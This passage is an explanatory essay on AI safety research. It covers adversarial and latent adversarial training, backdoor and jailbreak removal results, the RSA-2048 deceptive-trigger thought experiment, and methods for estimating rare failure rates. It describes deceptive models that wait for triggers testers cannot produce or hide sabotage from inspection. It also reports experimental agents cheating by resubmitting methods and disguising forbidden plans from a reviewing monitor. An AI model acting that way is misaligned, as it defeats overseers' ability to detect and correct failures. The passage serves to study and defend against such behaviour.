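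Chen and colleagues checked whether models were learning only to pass the tests, a problem that had troubled Redwood. For each failure, they hid one set of tests from the agents, and the highest-scoring method improved results on the hidden tests for all ten failures. The chosen methods also did better on almost every failure when checked with Petri, an automated auditor that tries to draw out bad behaviour in multi-turn conversations. They still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents trained against only one set of tests, the improvement did not carry over to others. Variety among the known failures seems to matter a great deal, as Redwood had suspected when its contractors kept repeating the same tricks.

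This is better evidence than Redwood had that training can prevent failures nobody has shown to the model. But the hidden tests covered new examples of a kind of failure the researchers had already named. A model that learns to resist new jailbreaks may be no less likely to fail in a way nobody has thought to test. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had earlier used an automated agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one family of jailbreaks, but they had also chosen those failures in advance.

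In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap on Petri's tests for the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that made the model more likely to recognise tests, which gave some protection against the false improvement described above. They did not check whether the gains would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

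A monitor confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by luck. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it. Chen and colleagues reported no methods from these attempts, but they warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that put more weight on its score might tamper with the tests themselves, and its developers would then believe they had removed a failure that was still there.

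Even the best of these results would be inadequate if each failure were a catastrophe. If a model initially fails in half of the test cases and a method closes 96% of the gap, the model still fails in 2% of them. That is a large improvement for a chatbot that tends to flatter its users, but a grid controller that caused a blackout in 2% of voltage emergencies would be far too dangerous to use.

Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures first among the ways their approach could break down. Some failures have no tests because they are new, and others because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. In either case, the agents have no score to improve. As one remedy, Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the next generation of AI's failures from those of earlier generations, so that developers can write the tests in advance. Like Uesato and colleagues'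 predictor, this model would help little with a kind of failure that first appears in a more capable system.

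## What if no one can construct the input that triggers the failure?

An adversary can train a model only on failures that the adversary can produce. Christiano imagined a model that behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Nobody can produce that failure, not even someone who understands the model perfectly.

RSA-2048 is the product of two prime numbers that nobody has published. A computer could check a proposed pair of factors almost instantly by multiplying them, but finding the factors is far harder. Most people can confirm that 53 × 61 is 3,233 much faster than they could find 53 and 61 from 3,233, and the gap widens enormously as the number grows.

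An adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to make the imagined model fail. Since the adversary can't do this, the model gets through adversarial training without failing. If somebody later publishes the factors, the model may read them and misbehave. Hubinger points out that a deceptive system could choose this trigger on purpose, because the factors will almost certainly never appear in training but might eventually appear in the real world.

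The same problem arises with any condition that is easier to recognise than to create. A grid controller could wait for a command with a valid digital signature, which any computer can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. It could also wait for the year 2030, like the system in Hubinger's earlier example. Changing the date on a message might not fool a well-informed system, because testers cannot write the real news of 2030. In Hubinger's most extreme example, the system waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. There may be no such proof, so an adversary could not even show that the failure is possible.

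Developers may be unable to recognise the trigger even when it arrives. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post about research by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, models detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker picks a normal function and a tampered one that gives the same answers on nearly all inputs. The defender receives either the normal function with a random input or the tampered one with its trigger, and has to tell which pair it was given. If the attacker can also choose the trigger, the defender can in general do no better than guess, because the attacker only has to find two functions that mostly agree and use an input on which they differ.

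### Describing the input instead of producing it

Christiano proposes making the adversary's task easier. A *relaxed adversary* may propose a *pseudo-input*, which describes a situation without constructing it, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer judges whether the model would behave unacceptably in that situation, and if so, training penalizes the model. An overseer who found the rule inside the imagined model could make this judgment without factoring RSA-2048.

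Christiano wants a standard of acceptable behavior that doesn't make a hard task much harder to do. People should also be content with any model that always meets the standard and earns a high average reward. An honest mistake counts as acceptable, and so does failing to do anything useful.

He also sets two requirements for pseudo-inputs. It must still be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on all of them, and if the model would behave unacceptably on any, the adversary must be able to find such a pseudo-input easily.

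These requirements are in tension. If the adversary may propose only complete inputs, a good model can pass, but so can the RSA-2048 model. If it may propose any description of an input, it can always win with "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone". No model behaves acceptably on an input fitting that description, so training would penalize good and bad models alike. Christiano would therefore allow "an input that contains X" and forbid descriptions like the earlier one.

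### Weighting each situation by its probability

Hubinger's 2019 post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* relies on probabilities instead of a fixed rule about which descriptions to allow. If α is a pseudo-input, the penalty is:

penalty = P(α) × P(unacceptable | α)

P(α) is the probability that an input in real use fits the description α, and P(unacceptable | α) is the probability that the model behaves unacceptably on an input that fits. The adversary looks for the α that makes the product of the two largest. The table gives invented numbers for a grid controller, counting everything the controller observes in a year as one input.

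| Pseudo-input | Chance that it occurs | Chance of sabotage if it occurs | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |
| The operators lose contact with the controller for a day | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Something happens that would make any controller commit sabotage | 0.000001% | 100% | 0.000001% |

The adversary proposes the factors, so the penalty is 0.1%. The adversary no longer gains much from the third description, because the overseer considers such an event very unlikely.

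The penalty can't exceed the model's total risk, since it counts only the failures that fit one description. It equals the total when the description covers every case in which the model fails. If the three situations never overlap and the controller has no other failures, its total risk is about 0.12%. The adversary could raise the penalty to that figure by proposing a single description that fits whenever any of the three situations happens.

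Estimating these probabilities from a network's internals is a research problem of its own. Hubinger would have an *amplified* version of the model do it, which in the simplest case is a person who can consult the model while working out an answer. The amplified model also acts as the adversary. Because it is unclear what probability means for an unsettled mathematical statement, he suggests asking for a price instead. The amplified model prices a contract that pays $1 if α is true and the model misbehaves, and refunds the full price if α is false. A fair price of 40 cents corresponds to a 40% chance of misbehaviour given α.

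The adversary could also just propose "an input on which this model behaves unacceptably". The second probability is then 1, and the overseer has to estimate the total risk with no help from the adversary. Hubinger still sees two uses for a separate adversary. Developers can require it to describe failures in a form that is easy to check, and can train it directly on how much its descriptions raise the overseer's estimate.

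### What the overseer would have to know

Hubinger lists four conditions for this to work, where ε is the highest risk the developers will accept:

1. If the overseer estimates that a model's risk is below ε, it really is below ε.
2. If a model's risk is above ε, some pseudo-input would convince the overseer of this.
3. The adversary can find that pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
4. Training can find, without too much difficulty, a good model whose risk the overseer confidently puts below ε.

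Hubinger argues that the first condition may be achievable for RSA-2048 even though the overseer cannot try the model on the factors. A condition on the input that the model cannot check should not affect what the model does, so the overseer can ignore it. The amplified model should also have whatever information the model has, including which conditions the model checks for.

The second and third conditions are easier because the overseer starts out uncertain, so the adversary only has to point to a danger that nobody has ruled out. Suppose the overseer has seen only good behaviour from a network but thinks there is a 5% chance that it hides a trigger. If ε is 0.01%, the network fails the check unless the overseer learns something reassuring about its internals.

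A good network that the overseer cannot understand fails for the same reason, which is why Hubinger considers the fourth condition the most critical. It requires an acceptable model that can be shown to be acceptable, without being much less capable or much harder to train. He concluded that the approach has little chance unless people can understand the model's internal workings to a significant degree.

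His list of hard cases supports the same conclusion. A system might behave well only because it has not yet thought long enough to discover that deception would serve its goal. It might keep learning while in use, through its own learning process that nobody has aligned. It might have an accurate idea of what its overseers find unacceptable, and use it to work out when they would miss something. In all these cases, the system could pass tests of its present behaviour. The overseer would need to know what the network believes, what it is trying to achieve, which factors most affect its decisions, and what it would do in situations nobody can construct.

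Hubinger describes three ways to get this knowledge: inspecting the trained network, rewarding it during training for being easy to understand, and designing its architecture to be easier to read. For example, developers might build a network with separate parts for its knowledge of the world, its planning and its goal, and check the goal directly. One reader doubted this plan, guessing that much intelligent thought does not divide neatly into such parts.

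Another problem is that the overseer is built from the model it judges, so if the model is deceptive, the overseer may be too. Hubinger would keep people involved and use an older version of the model, one the developers already trust, as the overseer. The developers would have to check each new version before training could produce one able to deceive the overseer. If a check after 1,000 training steps revealed a problem, they could test the version from step 500, then keep halving the range that contains the first bad version. They would find that version in about ten tests and could retrain from just before it.

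### Changing the network's internal state

Adam Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) proposes a relaxed adversary that changes the network's *activations*, the numbers each layer passes to the next, so it doesn't have to describe a situation. Jermyn calls the model the Agent and the adversary the Surgeon. The Agent processes an ordinary input, and the Surgeon searches for a change to the activations that makes the Agent do badly. Training then adjusts the Agent to behave well despite the change.

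If some activation in the network records whether the factors of RSA-2048 have appeared, the Surgeon can switch it on without knowing the factors. The Agent will then misbehave as though it had seen them, and training can correct the misbehavior. Jermyn compares the Surgeon's changes to intrusive thoughts, which the Agent has to learn not to act on.

In symbols, the method looks for the parameters θ that achieve:

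min over θ of the sum, over training examples, of [max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ B

Here f is the first part of the network, g is the rest, x is an input, y is the desired output, and L is the loss, or error. The inner search finds the change δ, within the size limit B, that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer search adjusts the network's parameters to reduce that loss.

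Both searches normally follow gradients, which show how the loss responds to small changes. Following gradients is much harder with text, because an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount. One implementation, in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), used 16 steps for the inner search and set B at 6, measuring δ by the square root of the sum of its squared changes. This limit allows a change of almost 6 in one activation, or almost 0.1 in each of 3,600 activations.

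Choosing the limit is hard. With no limit, the Surgeon can change the last layer so that a language model outputs the word "kill", whatever the rest of the network has computed. Jermyn suggests keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers, allowing it to change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change.

One reader replied that such a cap could miss the RSA-2048 switch. Suppose an activation is normally 0, rises to 100 when the factors appear, and causes sabotage above 50. If the Surgeon can change each activation by at most 5, it cannot turn the switch on directly. It would have to find many small changes earlier in the network that add up to a large one, which might be as hard as finding the factors. The reader suggested limiting the total change instead, so that the Surgeon could make one big change or many small ones.

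### Results so far

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested the method on *trojans*, hidden responses that the researchers had planted in their models, each set off by its own trigger. They then trained the models further without showing them the triggers, and checked whether the trojans still worked.

In an image classifier, latent adversarial training gave better combinations of accuracy and robustness than ordinary adversarial training. By the researchers' measure, its improvement was 68% greater for trojans triggered by a patch added to the picture, but only 1.5% greater for those triggered by natural features of the scene. On Redwood Research's injury stories, its advantage was about 1%.

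Results for the language model Llama-2-7B-chat were mixed. Casper and colleagues planted the same trojans in two experiments with different training data. Latent adversarial training removed them better in one experiment, and ordinary adversarial training did better in the other. With some settings, either method entrenched a trojan more firmly. They also found latent adversarial training less predictable, because the results depended on which layer they attacked. They had no principled way to choose the limit on the changes.

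Their adversary tried to cause any error it could. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used a *targeted* adversary, which tries to draw out a specific harmful answer. The table shows how often jailbreaks worked on Llama-3-8B. The last column gives the results of training the model to refuse harmful requests while the adversary changes both its representation of the input words and its later activations.

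| Attack | Original model | Refusal training alone | With adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker writes the start of the model's answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| A program adds text optimised to defeat the model | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Another AI model repeatedly rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |

The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On an older Llama model, the method matched or beat an earlier form of adversarial training on all but one measure, using less than 1/700 of the computation. The researchers could still find jailbreaks by hand.

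Sheshadri and colleagues also report that their method made it much easier to remove trojans without knowing the trigger, and suggest that it solves the problem in *Sleeper Agents*. But the method needed at least a vague description of the harmful response. Developers who suspect that a controller might sabotage the grid could train against sabotage without guessing when it would happen. If they had no idea what the controller might do, they would have no target to give the adversary. Training with an untargeted adversary avoids this problem, but it did much worse against some jailbreaks.

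Later research found that the adversary's attacks can be too similar. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier methods find one change to the activations at a time, which tends to produce one kind of harmful answer. Real jailbreaks also produce role play, computer code and answers in other languages.

Their adversary finds several changes at once and measures how each one shifts the activations in a deeper layer. It scores the set by the *nuclear norm*, which is larger when the shifts are big and point in different directions. Two shifts of length 1 score about 1.41 if they point in the same direction and 2 if they are at right angles. Chen and colleagues report that training against these attacks made three open models substantially more resistant to jailbreaks while keeping them useful. The training still began with harmful requests, so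 the researchers had chosen the general kind of failure in advance.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) tries to make models resist harmful requests without training on harmful examples. Earlier versions of latent adversarial training used between 500 and 4,500 such examples, along with at least 150,000 harmless ones. This version uses 66 statements about personality traits. The adversary looks for changes that make the model respond out of character, so any resistance to harmful requests has to generalize from that training. Other work aims to reduce the computation the method needs. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), for example, leaves the original network unchanged and trains only a small added component.

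The trojan experiments come closest to the RSA-2048 problem, because the testers know a trigger that the corrective training never uses. But the researchers planted those trojans with ordinary training that did not encourage the model to conceal them. A deceptive system that had chosen its own trigger might be much harder to correct.

### Proving that the failure cannot happen

Christiano sees verification as another way to make the adversary's task easier, because a proof would cover even inputs nobody can construct. The most direct proof would check every possible input, which would take far too long. A shorter proof covers many cases together, usually by including some that could never occur.

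Suppose two parts of a network copy the same sensor reading, which is always between 0 and 1, and the network outputs the first copy minus the second. The output is always 0. A crude proof might use only the range of each copy and not the fact that they are equal. It could not rule out an output of 1, with the first copy at 1 and the second at 0. This amounts to letting the adversary set the two copies separately, which no real sensor reading could do. If this adversary cannot cause a failure, no real input can, but the network might still be safe even if the adversary succeeds.

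A proof of this kind could handle the RSA-2048 model by allowing its switch to be either on or off. This would reveal the sabotage without factoring the number, but it would also reject a harmless model whose switch no input could ever turn on.

Christiano identifies two main difficulties. One is complexity, which makes it extremely hard to prove anything about a network that does interesting computation. He hoped developers could train networks to be easier to verify, and prove only simple properties that the networks satisfy by a wide margin. In the sensor example, if outputs were dangerous only above 5, the crude proof would be enough.

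The other difficulty is that a proof needs an exact statement of what counts as unacceptable, and nobody can write one for most of the catastrophes that matter. Christiano suggested training a slow, careful model of the overseer and proving that a faster network never does anything the slow model would reject. The slow model then has to be right about what the overseer would reject. Developers might start with a very simple overseer that they can model reliably, then use verification to build trusted models of stronger overseers step by step.

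His third suggestion doesn't require an exact specification. Instead, a judge would assess the adversary's enlarged set of attacks, including the impossible ones. The result would be statistical rather than a proof in the usual sense. Christiano thought none of these ideas was satisfactory on its own. Shah considered the lack of a specification a deal-breaker unless developers combined verification with other methods, partly because consulting an overseer takes so many resources.

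### Blaming good models and missing bad ones

A relaxed adversary can find failures that would never occur in practice because, as Casper and colleagues note, real inputs cannot produce every possible set of activations. They kept each activation within the range observed on unaltered inputs, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

This matters most for abilities that are both useful and dangerous. To defend a power grid, a controller may need to predict what a saboteur would do. If the Surgeon can connect that prediction to the controller's own actions, the controller will commit sabotage. Penalizing it for this might remove an ability it needs. One commenter on the RSA-2048 example raised this objection but expected that turning an aligned model hostile would take a larger change than exposing a deceptive one. If so, some limit on the size of the adversary's changes would let it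 expose the deceptive model without turning the aligned one hostile. The experiments with jailbreaks and trojans do not show that such a limit exists for a system that is trying to hide its goal.

A deceptive model could also make the change needed to expose it much larger. It might scramble the RSA-2048 rule and spread it across the network, and there is no quick general way to tell whether two circuits compute the same thing. Jermyn did not think latent adversarial training could fix a model once its deception was robust. He hoped that early deception would involve a simple switch, which the Surgeon could find while it was still exposed.

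Training against any method of looking inside a model can also hide failures from that method without removing them. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 trained controllers contain a hidden rule for sabotage, and an inspection tool detects 90 of them. If the developers discard those 90, 10 of the remaining 910 controllers, or 1.1%, are dangerous. Suppose they instead train the 90 until the tool no longer detects the rule, but only half of them lose it and the other half keep it in a form the tool cannot detect. All 1,000 controllers now pass inspection, but 55 of them, or 5.5%, are dangerous. This is the risk behind Christiano's warning that training might leave only the failures people cannot understand.

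Latent adversarial training has the same weakness. A reader of Jermyn's proposal suggested that the Agent's internals might become too complicated for the Surgeon to attack, without the Agent becoming any safer. The reply was that this could happen.

Hubinger agreed that training against the overseer's judgement could produce a model that only appears acceptable, and called this one of the main concerns. But he argued that the judgement only has to stop a deceptive model from developing, not withstand one that already exists. While the model is not yet deceptive, the danger is ordinary *overfitting*, in which the model is fitted to quirks in the score used to train it. He thought this was solvable, perhaps by enforcing a property that is easy to check and rules out deception, such as optimizing only for the immediate task. However, if the overseer missed the first deceptive version, later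 versions could learn to pass every check, and the record would look the same as if the method had worked.

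## How can a failure rate be estimated when no failure has been seen?

Hubinger's relaxed adversary needs an estimate of how likely a model is to misbehave, even when the probability is tiny. Ordinary testing cannot provide one, because a million trials without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 3 in a million (the rule of three). The rate could be 1 in a million or 1 in a trillion, and researchers need evidence other than chance failures to tell which.

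### Making failures common and correcting for it

*Importance sampling* estimates how often a system fails by running an altered version that fails more often. The ice-storm example applied this method to the situations a system encounters, but it also works for the system's own random choices, such as the words a language model picks.

Let p(x) be the probability that the original system produces the output x, and q(x) the probability that the altered version does. Let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. After drawing k outputs from the altered version, researchers estimate the original's failure rate as:

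estimate = (1/k) × [h(x₁)·p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(x_k)·p(x_k)/q(x_k)]

Each output has a weight of p/q, the probability that the original model produces it divided by the probability that the altered version does. If the altered version produces a particular failure a thousand times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered version can produce every failure that the original can.

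Suppose a grid controller causes a blackout if it opens switches A and B in the same hour. It opens each by mistake with a probability of 0.1%, independently of the other, so the chance of a blackout is 1 in a million. In a simulator, the developers run an altered controller that opens each switch half the time. This causes a blackout in a quarter of runs, and they weight each blackout by (0.001/0.5)², or 0.000004. In 1,000 runs they see about 250 blackouts, which gives an estimate of 250 × 0.000004 / 1,000, or 1 in a million. The typical error is about 5%. They would need more than 300 million runs of the original controller to get the same accuracy.

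The method can go badly wrong if the altered version fails in a different way from the original. Suppose the original controller also causes a blackout by raising the voltage in 9 of every million runs, so that its true failure rate is 10 in a million. The altered controller mostly fails by opening switches and makes the voltage mistake only once in 10 million runs. Almost every batch of 1,000 runs then contains no voltage failures, and the estimate is 1 in a million, a tenth of the true rate. About one batch in 10,000 does contain a voltage failure, which has a weight of 90 and raises the estimate to about 9%. The average over all possible batches is still correct, but that is little use to developers who run only one. An ordinary batch also shows no sign of the error, because its 250 blackouts all have the same small weight and the result looks precise.

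For language models, an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its words. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 100 words, the weight is 1.1^100, or about 14,000. The altered model therefore has to fail much more often than the original while staying close to it in almost everything it writes.

### Unsafe copies of language models

Angell and colleagues built their altered models by *activation steering*. They collected safe and unsafe examples, averaged the model's activations in one layer over each group, and took the difference between the averages. Adding a multiple of this difference to the model's activations as it writes makes harmful answers more likely.

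They had two ways of keeping the unsafe copy close to the original. They could blend the two models' probabilities for each next word, or let the copy write only the beginning of an answer and have the original finish. They generated answers with many random combinations of steering strength, blend and length of the beginning, then picked the combination under which the harmful answers were most probable, giving more weight to those the original was more likely to write. They made this choice using a tenth of the requests and kept the same settings for the rest.

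With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 samples of the original model. Angell and colleagues report matching ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, and helped most when the behaviour was rare. But the comparison excluded requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it gives little evidence of how accurate the method is for much smaller probabilities.

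Angell and colleagues used the same method and found that harmless rewordings can raise the risk of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. When they sampled answers to the rewordings they had rated most dangerous directly, harmful answers appeared about as often as predicted. Some estimates for the original wordings, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, were too small to check this way.

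*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that activation steering needs examples of the failure, both to build the unsafe copy and to tune it. If the failure is rare enough, finding those examples is the problem researchers started with. The paper's method, *iterative unalignment*, instead trains the copy's parameters using a signal that rises smoothly as the copy gets closer to the event, so training can begin before the event has ever occurred. A penalty keeps the copy near the original, and the method adjusts the penalty's strength when a few samples start to dominate the weights.

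Yang and colleagues tested this on more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, in models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the setting that was easiest to verify, for events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, after accounting for training the copy. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth.

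The test events had true probabilities that could be worked out independently, such as whether a particular word appears. It is much less clear what smooth signal would lead a copy towards sabotaging a power grid. A copy trained to commit sabotage might also do it differently from the original, as the altered controller did when it opened switches and hardly ever raised the voltage. Checking for uneven weights would not reveal this difference if the original's kind of sabotage never appeared in the sample.

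### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Making an unsafe copy of a capable agent has its own risks. Schwarzer and Niekum warn in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during testing. Developers can instead measure how close a system comes to failing in each test and extrapolate from the worst results.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this to language models. They started from the *elicitation probability* of a query, p, which is the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. This can be above zero even if every answer the testers sampled was harmless. They converted it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries. Extreme value theory suggests that among the highest scores, the share of queries above a given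 score, S(ψ), roughly follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a test and extended it to predict how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set. Under this rule, the logarithm of the highest risk shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the invented example below, it halves.

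| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A developer who tried 1,000 queries once each would probably see no harmful answers. The forecast would still be that a set of 100,000 queries is likely to include one with about a one-in-ten chance of producing a harmful answer each time it is tried.

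Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, as were 72% of forecasts over a wider range of test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time. In most experiments, they saved computation by measuring the probability of the model giving one fixed sentence containing the information, which may differ from the probability of it giving any useful answer.

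Importance sampling can give a better measure. Angell and colleagues estimated the risk of 7,725 reworded requests and used 30% of them to predict the highest risks among the rest, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests could be harder.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues can fail on real prompts. They used toxic messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. A forecast can be too low because the highest scores do not follow a straight line, or because real use includes a rare kind of query that the test lacked.

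Their solution is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. At each step, they randomly divide a set of queries into a small group representing the test and a large group representing deployment. They forecast the large group's highest risks from the small group and adjust the model to reduce the error. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error for new passwords by a factor of about 60. In a simple navigation task with rare traps, it reduced the error by a factor of 14, about as much as ordinary training for higher reward did.

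A forecast can also become more accurate because the model becomes worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard against this, and with a fixed division of the queries, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking a password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore drops any adjustment aimed at raising a query's risk. The training data included the rare attacks, although the small test usually did not. The experiment gives no evidence that training would make the model's response to an unknown kind of attack predictable.

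### Estimates from outside the model

Outside testers often have no access to a model's internals or its word probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RareTrap, a method that needs only the model's answers. RareTrap uses a second model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into prompts, which fixes how likely each prompt is. It scores the answers for severity, keeps the prompts that produced the worst ones, and varies those prompts to create a new batch whose answers are at least as severe. It then repeats the process.

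Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives the probability of the final event. If the method keeps the worst tenth three times, and half of the last batch crosses the threshold, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. Eshra and colleagues applied RareTrap to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations. The failures studied were extremely long answers and, for the ten models with public parameters, endless repetition.

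Those failures come in degrees, so the method can approach them gradually, but a system that waits for a good opportunity to sabotage a grid may not show milder sabotage first. The prompts are also unlike what people normally type, and the probabilities changed with the model that generated them. Eshra and colleagues say their numbers allow comparisons under controlled conditions but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

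### Calculating the rate from the network's internals

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating failure rates without finding any inputs that cause failures. The Center argues that adversarial training leaves rare failures behind. Attackers may stop finding failures even though their search still has a small chance of finding one. Users may later try inputs that the attackers missed, or search with more computing power. A deceptive system may also behave well whenever it suspects an attack.

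The Center treats the attackers' search as a probability distribution D over inputs. The goal is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 for an input x drawn from D, where M is the model and C is a catastrophe detector that returns 1 for a catastrophic action.

Even a deceptive system that is very good at recognising tests should occasionally mistake one for a real opportunity. If this happens once in a trillion tests, nobody will see it. But a harmless system should have a far lower failure rate, because it would have to cause a complicated catastrophe by accident. An estimate of the failure rate could therefore be quite inaccurate and still distinguish a deceptive system from a harmless one. This argument does not help if the system waits for something that never appears under D, and it requires a detector that recognises the catastrophe.

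*Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center, gives a simple example of how knowing a network's structure could help. Suppose the detector returns 1 only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of 1 in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 1 in 10^18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas waiting to see the conditions occur together would take about 10^18.

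The estimate holds only if the three conditions are independent. If one hidden plan in the network produced all three, the true probability could be 1 in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* discusses this danger and argues that deception would lie in how a network's parts interact. The analysis therefore has to divide the network into pieces that are simple and cannot work together towards a bad result.

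One of the Center's methods works through a network layer by layer. It starts with a mathematical description of the inputs, such as a bell curve, and calculates roughly how the first layer's activations would vary. It uses that result to do the same for the second layer, and so on to the output, where it estimates the probability of a catastrophe.

Wu and Hilton (2024) ran an early test of this general approach in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using small language models with one, two or four layers. The rare event was a particular word, or part of a word, becoming the model's top choice after a random input. They used about 4 billion inputs to measure the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

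Wu and Hilton's main internal method split the model's final activations into two parts, assumed that the parts were independent, and paired every first part with every second part. This turned 65,000 real samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling over the inputs. Wu and Hilton remained interested in internal methods because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. If an adversary can't find such inputs, importance sampling probably won't either.

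In 2025 the Center adopted a more concrete goal, the *matching sampling principle*. This is the conjecture that for any kind of network, given a suitable explanation of its structure, an estimate deduced from that structure can be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. Such estimates, which the Center calls *mechanistic*, never rely on untested inputs resembling tested ones.

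For example, suppose a program takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, and a simple analysis suggests that its average output is 0. Somebody then tries 100 inputs, and the program outputs 1 every time. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no explanation for the pattern would correct its estimate only for those 100 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs, giving an average of about 0.0001. That is far too low if the program always outputs 1, but the Center wants this rule because it stops a deceptive system from earning trust simply by behaving well in tests.

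In 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported the main success so far. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple kind of neural network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the Center estimated the average output without running the network, in some cases matching the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was larger for rare outputs. With about as much computation as N samples, the relative error was sometimes below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N. In those cases, the computation needed for a million samples could give a useful estimate of an event with a probability of 1 in 100 million.

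These networks were untrained and had random parameters. Training creates patterns that the algorithm does not track, and any dangerous behaviour would lie in those patterns. The Center hopes to record each new pattern as training creates it and pass the record to the estimator. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* admits that the Center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies trained language models, but it searches their activations by adaptive sampling instead of deducing the probability from the network's structure.

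### Deciding and training with an estimate

An estimated failure rate can help developers decide whether to deploy a system. Suppose they estimate that a controller causes a blackout once in 100 million actions. Over ten million actions, the chance of at least one blackout is about 10%. If the operators will accept only a 0.1% chance, they need a rate near 1 in 10 billion or far fewer actions. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 16 in either direction, the chance of a blackout could be anywhere from 0.6% to 80%. Even the low end exceeds 0.1%, so the operators can reject this controller despite the uncertainty. With a somewhat lower estimate, the range could include 0.1%, and the decision would remain open.

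An estimate can also serve as a training target. In ordinary training, a penalty for blackouts has no effect on a batch that contains no blackouts. An estimated probability can be above zero before any blackout has occurred, so training can reduce it at every step. As Wu and Hilton point out, this amounts to adversarial training when the estimate comes from importance sampling, since only the failures that the search finds count. Training against an estimate from the network's internals could in principle reduce failures that nobody has found. The Center trained a small network against a mechanistic estimate as a demonstration, but the results were no better than with ordinary training.

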